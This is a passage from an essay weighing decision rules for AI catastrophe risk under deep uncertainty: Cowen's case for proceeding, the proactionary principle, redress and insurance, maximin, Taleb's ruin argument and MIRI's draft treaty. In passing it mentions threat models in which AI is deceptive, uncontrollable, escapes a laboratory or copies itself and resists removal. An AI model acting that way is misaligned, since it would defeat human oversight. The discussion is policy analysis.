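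Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered Cowen's essay almost line by line. He shares much of Cowen's outlook. He wants faster growth and lighter regulation for nearly every technology, and he thought the direct risks of the AI systems of 2023 were acceptable. But if someone told him that everybody would have to fly eventually, he would work on making the plane safe. The end of the quiet period does not determine which technologies will follow it, how fast they will come or what tests they must pass first.

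Mowshowitz also disputes the comparison with printing. In his view, past technologies such as presses and engines turned out well because they were tools that people controlled, and nothing more intelligent was working against people's aims. That would no longer hold for machines that outthink people and pursue their own goals. Change was also slower then, and most Europeans could have ignored Gutenberg's press until the Reformation, some 80 years later.

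Another weakness of the historical record as a guide is that it cannot include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to write it. A long run of inventions that did more good than harm is therefore decent evidence about the ordinary dangers of inventions, but much poorer evidence about the danger of human extinction.

Mowshowitz concedes more on the race with China. He supposes, using numbers he does not endorse, that building advanced AI quickly in America would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that letting China build it would have a 75 per cent chance. Going ahead might then be the least bad choice. But this would be a reason to go ahead despite an enormous danger, not a reason to treat the danger as negligible because nobody can measure it.

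Cowen's doubts about cooperation have held up fairly well. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their systems while they work out how to proceed safely. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the proposal, but President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto doubts that a slowdown will happen. He also thinks that two American companies are so far ahead that the West need not lose its lead by slowing down, which weakens the other half of Cowen's argument. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, and so induces its rivals to race as well. If he is right, people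 who speed up for fear of falling behind help to cause the race.

### Cowen's position in 2026

Cowen has not changed his position. In *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Long Game, he described the cleverest AI systems as very Western and called this arguably the biggest soft-power win in history. In May 2026, he told an audience in New York that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, and that the hard part would be the psychological, social and institutional adjustment (Fortune, 2026). That summer, he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI, since the foundations of the technology would survive even the bankruptcy of a big AI company.

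This last claim weakens Cowen's advice, because there is little point in urging people not to slow AI if nothing can slow it. He can reply that one country may still fall behind even if the world as a whole will not stop, but his advice is then more about who should lead than about whether AI is safe enough to build.

Cowen has also challenged people who fear catastrophe to bet on it. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he suggests that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that are "seriously out of the money". A put is the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. If a share index stands at 100, a put at 60 is cheap because it pays nothing unless the index falls by more than 40 per cent. If the index fell to 30, the put would pay 30. Few of them buy such puts, and Cowen suspects that deep down they do not expect AI to turn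 out so badly.

He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it will kill everyone. A bet on falling prices would lose money if the economy boomed and be useless if everyone died. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety has mostly been optimistic, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia.

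Someone who expects a sudden end has no reason to buy the puts, so their refusal is little evidence of how probable they think that end is. Cowen replies that many of the bad scenarios, and perhaps almost all, pass through stages of visible catastrophe in which the puts would pay out well before everyone died. His case for going ahead depends heavily on whether he is right about this, because humanity would then get warnings and possibly a chance to act on them.

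### More's proactionary principle

Max More's proactionary principle is a rule for technology in general. It grew out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, which More chaired. Its supporters meant it to replace the precautionary principle, which they thought favoured the status quo and ignored the harm that restrictions do. They argued that if people had applied the precautionary principle consistently in the past, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity supply or X-rays.

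The July 2005 version of *The Proactionary Principle* places the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Its clause on objectivity requires decision makers to produce explicit forecasts, disclose how they made them, choose disinterested experts, use a devil's advocate and submit to review. They must treat technological and natural risks on the same basis, so a synthetic poison counts the same as an equally harmful natural one. The clause on proportionality permits restrictions only where the possible impact is both severe and significantly probable. Even then, decision makers should discount the harm if people could adapt to it, and should match the restriction to the size of the probable effect. They must also set a trigger for revisiting the decision, far enough ahead that conditions may have changed.

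A government could follow all this and still restrict AI. How far it went would depend on which clauses it stressed, because they conflict. The clause on triage puts known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and a list of priorities puts immediate threats before distant ones and more certain threats before less certain ones. AI catastrophe would rank near the bottom on these criteria. But the same list also puts risks to human life above risks to other species and irreversible impacts above temporary ones, and it favours the measure with the highest expected value. On those criteria, a threat of extinction could come first.

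The principle treats prioritising the more certain threat as a way to maximise expected value, but the two can conflict. A hazard that is certain to kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of 1,000, while a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million.

In a later draft of *The Proactionary Principle*, dated November, More (2005) merged triage into the list of priorities and added a clause on respecting trade-offs. He acknowledges that people value things differently and asks that they be free to make their own trade-offs whenever feasible. This suits a risky sport or an experimental medicine, where the person who accepts the danger bears most of it. The clause offers little help with extinction, because nobody can accept that risk for themselves alone.

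The principle is harder to apply when the probability is truly unknowable. If a regulator must show a significant probability of harm before restricting anything, and nobody can show a probability at all, no restriction on AI could pass, however terrible the possible outcome. If the regulator goes by expected value, it needs a probability estimate that nobody can supply. The principle works best when experts can make forecasts that others can check, and it gives no clear instruction without them.

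### Harm and ruin

In 2023 More applied his approach to AI in an essay on existential risk and "existential opportunity". Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that More had left out the most promising course, developing the technology responsibly. A traveller who sees a fertile valley across a dangerous river can look for a better crossing or build a bridge instead of turning back or plunging in.

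More rejected this account of his view in a reply beneath Wood's article, pointing out that his essay had listed measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing. He wanted makers and users of AI to answer for harm through liability law, product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central department for AI because he expected the industry to capture it and its officials to follow their own incentives. He cited the American nuclear regulator as an example of regulation gone wrong.

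They also disagreed about how to combine the probabilities. More had quoted a list of eight conditions, including that an AI be deceptive, uncontrollable and self-improving, and had suggested that catastrophe required all of them. If each condition had an even chance and they were independent, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. Wood answered that catastrophe could arrive by several routes, such as hacking, design flaws or unforeseen interactions between AI systems, so the probabilities accumulate. Four independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. More largely accepted the point for the full range of AI risks, but still thought his list was relevant to the specific doom scenario he had been discussing.

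Wood also distinguishes "harm", where a failure would be local, from "ruin", where it could be global. He agrees with More that people should be free to make mistakes and learn from them in cases of harm, but asks for a different approach to ruin. More saw little in Wood's practical proposals that was incompatible with his own. Yet the principle itself favours "compensation and remediation instead of prohibition", and the tools More prefers work mainly after something has gone wrong, when, in a case of ruin, it might be too late to use them.

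### Redress instead of prediction

The economist Bronwyn Howell turns a similar preference into a plan for regulators. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) observes that AI rules in Europe and the United States rely on risk management, which means identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and how serious it is, and controlling it. Howell thinks this is probably good enough for older AI programs that manipulate symbols by precise rules. But generative AI adapts continually and produces endless variety, and people use it within social systems that, like the AI itself, nobody fully understands. Regulators cannot use risk management to control a harm that nobody could have known about beforehand.

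Howell therefore accepts that society will suffer some harm while it learns. The report recommends rules for particular uses of AI rather than general rules, and ways to redress harm. It favours insurance as a way to handle the uncertainty.

This plan is attractive for most uses of AI. A regulator does not need to predict how often a loan-screening program will treat applicants unfairly, provided that victims can prove it and obtain compensation. The prospect of paying compensation also gives the program's maker a reason to guard against faults the regulator never imagined. And a rule about lending does not restrict people who use similar software for other purposes, such as translating a novel.

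Redress, however, needs a claimant. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* describes redress as a series of steps that include collecting evidence to support a claim and responding to the decision. After human extinction, there would be nobody to take these steps and no court to hear the case.

The threat of having to pay compensation loses its power to deter even for disasters well short of extinction, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected bill is at most $10 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the danger would save the world far more than it cost, but the shareholders would lose money by paying for it. Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap, but to set a premium for an unprecedented catastrophe,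 an insurer would need the kind of knowledge that Howell thinks nobody has.

### What trial and error requires

The proactionary principle also emphasizes learning by acting, and for most inventions there is no substitute for it. But a failed trial is useful only if people survive it, work out what went wrong and can still repair or withdraw the invention. Extinction would rule out all three. A permanent loss of control over AI could leave everyone alive and aware of the mistake but unable to undo it.

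The hope is that people will learn from smaller failures before one causes extinction. Cowen expects such failures to come first, and some have, but they help only if the people who can act on them do so. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he cited the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as a sign that companies did not fully control what they were building. The heads of rival companies endorsed this lesson, but the American and Chinese governments rejected the slowdown.

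People may also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Mowshowitz expects safeguards that work on present systems to stop working suddenly once systems become capable enough, so a good record would encourage people to trust the safeguards just before they failed. Cowen has some reason to expect more time, since he argues in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once* that the main bottleneck may be how quickly people adopt AI, and that productivity gains may therefore arrive more slowly than many expect. Slow adoption would give people longer to find faults that appear in everyday use, but not to catch a system that escaped from a laboratory before anyone had adopted it.

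### Two ways for the argument to succeed

In the decision table, Proceed does far worse than the alternatives if AI is dangerous, and an argument for going ahead has to show otherwise. It could show that people would be able to correct their errors, so that unrestricted development would do only limited damage even if AI were dangerous. Or it could show that restraint is no safer, perhaps because a rival would build the same system anyway. The last two columns below give illustrative values for these two cases.

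| Option | AI is benign | AI is dangerous, original values | AI is dangerous, errors can be corrected | AI is dangerous, restraint is no safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | −50 | −1000 |
| Staged | 70 | −50 | −50 | −1000 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1000 |

If people can correct their errors, Proceed does at least as well as Staged in both states, so choosing between them doesn't require a probability. Compared with Halt, Proceed risks a loss of 50 for a gain of 100, the sort of gamble societies take with most new technologies. If restraint is no safer, Proceed does at least as well as both alternatives in both states, so someone who put the chance that AI is dangerous at 90 per cent would make the same choice as someone who put it at 1 per cent.

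A small change in the numbers overturns that second result. Suppose that Staged reduced the loss by only 3 per cent, from −1000 to −970. It would be better by 30 if AI were dangerous and worse by 30 if AI were benign, so the choice would again depend on which was more likely. Cowen gives good reasons to think that holding back has dangers of its own, but to do without a probability he would need to show that it adds almost no safety. His own agnosticism makes that difficult, because if nobody can foresee the long-term effects of building AI, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about the effects of delaying it.

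## The case for precaution

Advocates of precaution can accept Cowen's premise that nobody can foresee what AI will do and still reject his advice. In their view, people who cannot rule out extinction should protect themselves before they know how likely it is. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how much precaution this idea requires, mostly in debates over pollution, climate change and new crops.

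### Weak and strong versions

The most influential statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version of the principle because governments may still refuse to act for other reasons, such as the expense.

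Strong versions of the precautionary principle treat uncertainty itself as a reason to act. Under the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, an activity should not go ahead unless people fully understand its potential adverse effects. The 1998 Wingspread Statement calls for precautions even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent.

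Druzin and colleagues start from the Rio wording and find that courts have developed it considerably. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state's duty of care covers activities whose dangers scientists cannot yet measure, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. By these standards, governments need not wait for AI researchers to agree. Druzin and colleagues also quote Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" in 1991, when the evidence for man-made climate change was weaker than it is now.

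Their own demand goes well beyond the Rio Declaration. They want governments to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. If the risk really is unknowable, this amounts to a permanent ban, because no developer could ever meet that condition.

### The charge of paralysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are self-defeating because regulation has risks of its own. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects some patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease it treats. If every step must first be shown to be safe, the regulator can neither approve the drug nor ban it. Sunstein suspects that people overlook this because they assume nature is benign and feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain.

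Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, applies the objection to AI. Restrictions would deprive society of some of AI's benefits, which already include faster vaccine development and better predictions of how proteins fold. The programme concludes that nobody can yet judge whether the harms of AI or the loss of those benefits would be worse, and that the precautionary principle does little to decide which.

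Opponents of AI regulation like to cite Sunstein, but Druzin and colleagues point out that he makes an exception for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He accepts precaution against such risks and calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Regulators could then act on weaker evidence and allow a large margin of safety, provided that they chose the cheapest means of achieving it. This cost-effectiveness requirement is less demanding than a cost-benefit test, because a regulator can meet it by choosing the cheaper of two equally good ways to secure a laboratory, without asking whether the security is worth its price.

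This narrower principle avoids paralysis as long as only one option could end in catastrophe. If restricting AI would reduce incomes and delay some cures, while leaving it unrestricted might kill everyone, the principle favours restriction. A requirement that measures be proportionate stops regulators from doing more harm than the protection requires.

The philosopher Neil Manson objected in 2002 that, for all anyone knows, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. A ban on AI, for example, might start a war. If a merely conceivable route to disaster is enough to trigger the precautionary principle, the principle again rules out both acting and not acting. Its defenders therefore insist that the threat be credible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars who disagree about much else in the principle seem to agree that the harm must be a realistic possibility.

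The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. The threshold for taking a risk of extinction seriously is therefore very low, but nobody can tell whether a threat meets it without some sense of how probable the threat is. Advocates of precaution still have to judge likelihood, though their judgements can be much cruder than those an expected-value calculation requires.

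### Maximin and when to use it

Maximin turns precaution into an exact rule that compares options only by their worst outcomes. The last column gives those outcomes for the running example.

| Option | AI is benign | AI is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Staged | 70 | −50 | −50 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since 0 is better than −50 and −1000, maximin selects Halt. The rule needs no probability, but it ignores most of the table. It would still select Halt if benign AI were worth 100 million under Proceed instead of 100, or if the worst outcome under Staged were −1.

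John Rawls, who made maximin famous in his 1971 theory of justice, did not recommend it for general use. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own position in it, and argued that three features of that situation made maximin suitable. The choosers have no reliable probabilities. They care very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees. And the options they reject could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three were present to the highest degree.

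In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions. He illustrated it with a choice between two options. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If they had no idea of the probabilities, nearly everyone would pick B, as maximin recommends. Sunstein notes that knowing the probabilities could reverse the choice. If A were 99.99999 per cent likely to pay the $100 and B were just as likely to end in the slap, A might look better.

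Gardiner's example supports a rule against risking being shot more clearly than it supports maximin. Suppose there is also an option C, walking away with nothing. Its worst outcome is better than a slap on the wrist, so maximin requires choosing C. But many people would risk a slap for $50, and they would not be reckless. They avoid the gun because being shot is intolerable and the extra $50 does not justify the risk. Once the remaining dangers are small, they care about the gains again.

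Gardiner requires the threat to be credible, and he thinks climate change meets all the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) criticises the principle on other grounds, using practices from navigation to argue that precaution takes many forms and that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. Sailors who cannot see the way ahead may slow down, post a lookout or drop anchor, and the most cautious choice depends on the ship and the water. The objection applies to AI, where a cap on computing power and a requirement for safety tests guard against different failures.

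### How well AI fits the conditions

AI catastrophe is credible enough to meet a low threshold. Many specialists take it seriously, and the RAND team found some physically possible routes to extinction. Extinction is also plainly an outcome that people can hardly accept.

The condition about probabilities is easier to meet than it sounds, because it also covers people who have estimates but are extremely unsure of them. So someone who gives expert judgement no weight could meet it, and so could someone who accepts a range as wide as 0.12 to 20 per cent.

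The condition that the gains forgone hardly matter is the hardest to meet. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst-case scenarios from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A rich and healthy person might think life is good enough already, but someone with an incurable disease could reasonably care a great deal about what better AI might help discover. A government deciding for both cannot assume that the gains hardly matter.

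*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that a halt would forgo beneficial capabilities, but its proposed agreement would let people keep using current AI. The guaranteed minimum would then include everything today's systems can do, and a halt would sacrifice only further improvements. This reduces the loss, but it is still substantial, since advocates of faster development expect most of the benefits to come from those improvements.

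In the running example, the condition about gains fits the choice between Proceed and Staged much better than the choice between Staged and Halt. Moving from Proceed to Staged gives up 30 if AI is benign and saves 950 if it is dangerous, and someone could easily care little about losing that 30. Moving from Staged to Halt gives up 70 to save 50, and someone who thinks 50 is worth saving cannot also care little about 70. Rawls's conditions therefore make a good case against Proceed, but they do not justify choosing Halt over Staged.

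That conclusion depends on setting the worst outcome of Staged at −50, which is right only if testing would always prevent catastrophe. If a dangerous system might pass every test and then kill everyone, the worst outcome of Staged is −1000, the same as for Proceed. Maximin would then rank the two options equally, even if testing made the disaster a thousand times less likely. Distrust of the tests is therefore a reason to prefer Halt.

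Tokson applies maximin to AI more directly than most. He argues that when a new technology creates a non-trivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome and regulate without waiting for precise figures. He described California's SB 1047, a bill to impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI, as a small step in the right direction.

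Maximin supports this if the only alternative is to leave AI unregulated, because −50 is better than −1000. If Halt is also an option, maximin favors Halt. Tokson needs a reason to stop short of Halt. He provides one when he concedes that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers thought the benefits it impeded outweighed the harms, but maximin doesn't allow that comparison. And if experts can estimate the chance of extinction, as he argues, he has less reason to use a rule that Rawls meant for people who have no reliable estimates.

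### Four objections to maximin

Sunstein has examined four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, and he names AI among the cases where the question arises. One objection is that the argument is trivial. If a society could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, it obviously should, and no philosophical argument is needed to show this. The cases are difficult when protection is expensive, and then Rawls's condition about gains no longer holds.

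Sunstein thinks this objection has some merit, so he relaxes the condition. A chooser can care about gains, but should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much maximin would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10, and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first. That is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 is a slight inconvenience, because it gives up a chance of 15, but maximin is much more attractive if the difference is between life and death. Making these judgements requires some idea of how much better or worse the outcomes are, but not their probabilities.

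Economists also objected to Rawls that only people with infinite aversion to risk would use maximin. In one example, the first option is 99.9999 per cent likely to bring great wealth and otherwise ends terribly. The second has a 60 per cent chance of a very bad result and a 40 per cent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin picks the second, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example supplies the probabilities that the chooser is supposed to lack. Someone who does not know whether the chance of the terrible outcome is one in a million or nine in ten is not being absurdly timid by avoiding it.

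The reply is weaker when the uncertainty is bounded. Sunstein concedes that if a terrible outcome has a probability somewhere between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, a strict maximin chooser would give up almost anything to prevent it, even though it is improbable even at the top of that range. Someone who trusted the superforecasters' low estimates for AI catastrophe could fairly object that maximin demands too much there as well.

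A more radical objection is that there is no such thing as uncertainty in Knight's sense. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that an observer could infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but this does not mean that the dogs know the odds. The political theorist Jon Elster makes a similar point about people. A political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the figure.

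The surveys on AI support Sunstein here, because the wording of the question changed the answers so much. Friedman's view may still be useful for describing choices, but it gives no reason to trust the probabilities that those choices imply.

The remaining objection is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators usually have past frequencies, or can at least put a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 per cent. Sunstein accepts this but replies that rare cases still occur, and that people face some of them now. For AI, the objection matters only to someone who thinks the evidence narrows the range enough to be useful. A range from about one in a thousand to one in five leaves most of the problem unsolved.

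### More than one possible catastrophe

Sunstein illustrates his own doubts about maximin with a different example. A society faces some hazards that might be catastrophic but whose probabilities nobody can state, and an equal number that are bad or extremely bad, with known probabilities of up to 90 per cent. It can eliminate any of them, but only at a high cost. If it follows maximin, it will spend its money on the possible catastrophes. It might then have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad event that is almost certain to happen, and it could ruin itself by paying for protection against dangers that were never real.

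The problem is worse if the government cannot afford to eliminate every hazard. Suppose ten unrelated hazards could each cause extinction and the government can afford to eliminate nine. Extinction is still the worst possible outcome whatever it does, so maximin gives it no reason to eliminate even one. Adding a column to the running example for an asteroid that caution about AI could not stop would have the same effect, because every row would then have the same worst outcome. Maximin therefore gives sensible advice about AI only to someone who considers AI by itself.

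Anyone who wants to protect against several catastrophes must decide which to tackle first by judging which are more probable or cheaper to prevent. For AI, this favours measures that leave resources for other dangers. The need to prioritise also explains why Gardiner's demand for credibility matters so much in practice, since without it the list of possible catastrophes would be endless.

Sunstein defends maximin, with qualifications. He thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and choosing caution does not bring extremely large losses. He also cites experiments in which people chose how to distribute goods. Most people preferred the highest average that kept everyone above a decent minimum, over either the highest average overall or the best deal for the worst off. He suggests that a sensible society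 would treat precautions similarly.

In the example, a floor of −100 would exclude Proceed but still let people choose Staged over Halt for the gains Staged offers. A floor of −40 would also exclude Staged. The choice of floor depends on a judgement about what people can bear, which no formula can supply. Sunstein still favours strong protection when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions.

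*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows that one can favour caution without claiming that the probabilities are unknown. A person may dislike uncertainty about probabilities, or may think worse outcomes deserve more attention even when the probabilities are precise. The paper argues that the second attitude is a better foundation for the precautionary principle, and that either can support giving the worst case extra weight without ignoring everything else.

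A simple rule of this kind, associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best outcomes. If the worst outcome gets a weight of one quarter, the scores are

Proceed: 0.25 × (−1000) + 0.75 × 100 = −175

Staged: 0.25 × (−50) + 0.75 × 70 = 40

Halt: 0.

Staged has the highest score. If the weight on the worst outcome rises to three quarters, Proceed scores −725 and Staged −20, so Halt wins. The weights express how cautious the chooser is, not how likely the outcomes are. Fairly mild caution is enough to reject Proceed, but choosing Halt requires much more.

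### Ruin

The former trader and essayist Nassim Taleb defends a strict precautionary principle for a narrow class of dangers. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) distinguish harm from ruin, much as Wood does, and define ruin as total, irreversible and able to spread through a whole system. They consider cost-benefit analysis suitable for ordinary harm, but where an action risks ruin, they oppose taking it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe.

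One of their arguments is that small risks of ruin add up. If each of n independent gambles has a probability q of ruin, the chance that at least one ends in ruin is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A small risk of ruin becomes a large one if it is taken often enough. A single gamble with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable, but the chance of ruin is 63 per cent over 10,000 such gambles and more than 99 per cent over 50,000. A gambler can recover from losing some money but not from ruin. If every new generation of AI had a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, the cumulative chance would be almost 10 per cent after ten generations and 63 per cent after a hundred.

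The arithmetic assumes that the risk of each gamble does not fall fast enough to keep the total risk below 100 per cent. If people learned from each generation of AI and halved the risk every time, starting at 1 per cent, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Taleb and colleagues are right that nobody should judge a gamble with extinction as if it were the last, but their theorem does not show that ruin is inevitable when the risk falls this quickly.

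Their other argument is that ruin is an infinite harm. They measure harm by how much is lost and for how long, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite gain can outweigh it. Replacing the −1000 in the table with an infinite loss would rule out Proceed, however small the chance that AI is dangerous.

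Treating extinction as infinitely bad makes some comparisons impossible. If Staged also carried a tiny chance of extinction, its expected harm would be infinite too, and a safeguard that cut the chance from one half to one in a million would appear to achieve nothing. Benefits raise a similar problem, because a cure or discovery that improved life forever would then count as an infinite gain. Extinction can be far worse than any ordinary disaster without being infinitely bad, and giving it a very large but finite value would allow these comparisons.

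Taleb and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that precaution leads to paralysis. Their strict principle forbids only experiments in which a single failure could bring down the whole system. When critics object that nothing is completely safe, and that people take a risk whenever they cross a road, they reply that pedestrians look before they cross and that one person's fatal mistake does not spread to everyone else. Most innovation is similar, since a local failure teaches others what to avoid. The principle would therefore leave a faulty loan-screening program to ordinary regulation, but it would apply to an AI system that could copy itself across the world's networks and resist removal.

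They also reject using a risky technology to fix another problem. To people who said that genetically modified crops would prevent famine, they replied that this was like playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and that governments could reduce hunger by simpler means. One could reply the same way to Cowen's hope that AI will help with other existential risks. That reply is convincing where simpler means exist, as they do for hunger, but less so for a danger that people don't know how to prevent without better technology.

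Genetically modified crops are an awkward choice of main example. Taleb and colleagues wanted severe limits on them in 2014, when such crops already made up almost 90 per cent of American maize, but kept small-scale nuclear energy outside the principle because its harms can be contained. Sunstein finds that earlier warnings about both technologies now seem badly out of date, and takes this as a reason for caution in applying such arguments. Taleb and colleagues would answer that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the next one safe. That is true, but if only a very long history can establish safety, no test of a new AI system could satisfy them.

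### A treaty against superintelligence

The most far-reaching proposal for precaution comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which countries would agree not to develop superintelligence or let anyone else develop it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

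*Article I* also bans work that materially advances towards superintelligence, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The notes explain that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Each advance may be safe, but the only certain way to find that point is to pass it, so the work has to stop early. Yudkowsky and Soares also advise against smaller first steps that would merely prepare for a later shutdown, because they doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

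The separate agreement that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025 applies this reasoning through numerical limits. It would prohibit training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The team chose low limits because limits set too high could be disastrous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so people could keep using it but could not legally train another on that scale. The agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms get more out of the same amount of computation.

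Unlike a pure maximin argument, the case for the treaty relies on claims about probability. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know roughly what the outcome will be, but not when it will come. For readers who are less sure, the November 2025 agreement argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry and others take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Someone who thinks the probability is wholly unknowable cannot use either claim. They can still use the argument for setting the limits low, but only if they think there is a credible danger somewhere beyond the limits.

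*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the decision as safety engineers would. If governments refuse the treaty and Yudkowsky and Soares are right, humanity dies out. If governments sign and the danger is not real, their countries lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind others that don't sign or that cheat. Extinction is also irreversible, while countries can withdraw from a treaty later.

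This asymmetry strongly favours the treaty if it would work. But the decision also depends on whether a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and whether governments must enact it now, and Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues much less fully for these two claims. They add that the book leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI and the possibility of safer training methods. A treaty that stopped superintelligence would leave existing systems available to people who want to build weapons with them, and its limits on research might prevent someone from finding a safer way to build more capable systems.

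## The case for using a rough probability anyway

Cowen's case for going ahead and the case for precaution both rest on some judgement of likelihood. A government deciding whether to let AI companies carry on has to judge whether catastrophe is likely enough to justify stopping them, even if it never mentions a number. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of confidence to be revised as evidence arrives, think it better to put a number on that judgement so that other people can dispute it.

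### What a choice reveals

Savage, the statistician whose view Friedman adopted, showed how to infer a person's probabilities from her choices. Suppose a woman can choose between a bet that wins a prize if AI causes a national blackout within ten years and a bet that wins the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100. If she prefers the blackout bet when ten of the balls are red, and the urn bet when twenty are, her probability of a blackout is between 10 and 20 per cent. Further choices would narrow that range. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if they had one exact probability for every event and were maximising expected value, with each outcome valued by how much they want it.

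People who break the rules of probability can accept bets that are certain to lose them money. Someone might pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if AI is dangerous, and another 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it is benign. She pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) rejects the usual objection that a sensible person can decline to bet, because nobody can avoid making decisions. A pedestrian at a crossing either crosses or waits, and a policymaker who does nothing about AI has still picked a policy. Phillips-Robins concludes that deep uncertainty is an incoherent concept in practical policymaking.

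The argument doesn't establish that much. An observer can usually infer only a wide range of probabilities from a single choice, since many different probabilities would lead to it, and even that inference works only if the chooser goes by expected value. Someone who follows maximin picks Halt without assigning any probability, so an observer would be wrong to infer that she thought AI very likely to be dangerous.

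Many people also violate Savage's conditions. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the prize is for red or for black. If their choices revealed probabilities, they would have to think that red and black were each less than 50 per cent likely to be drawn from the second urn, which is impossible because every ball is one or the other.

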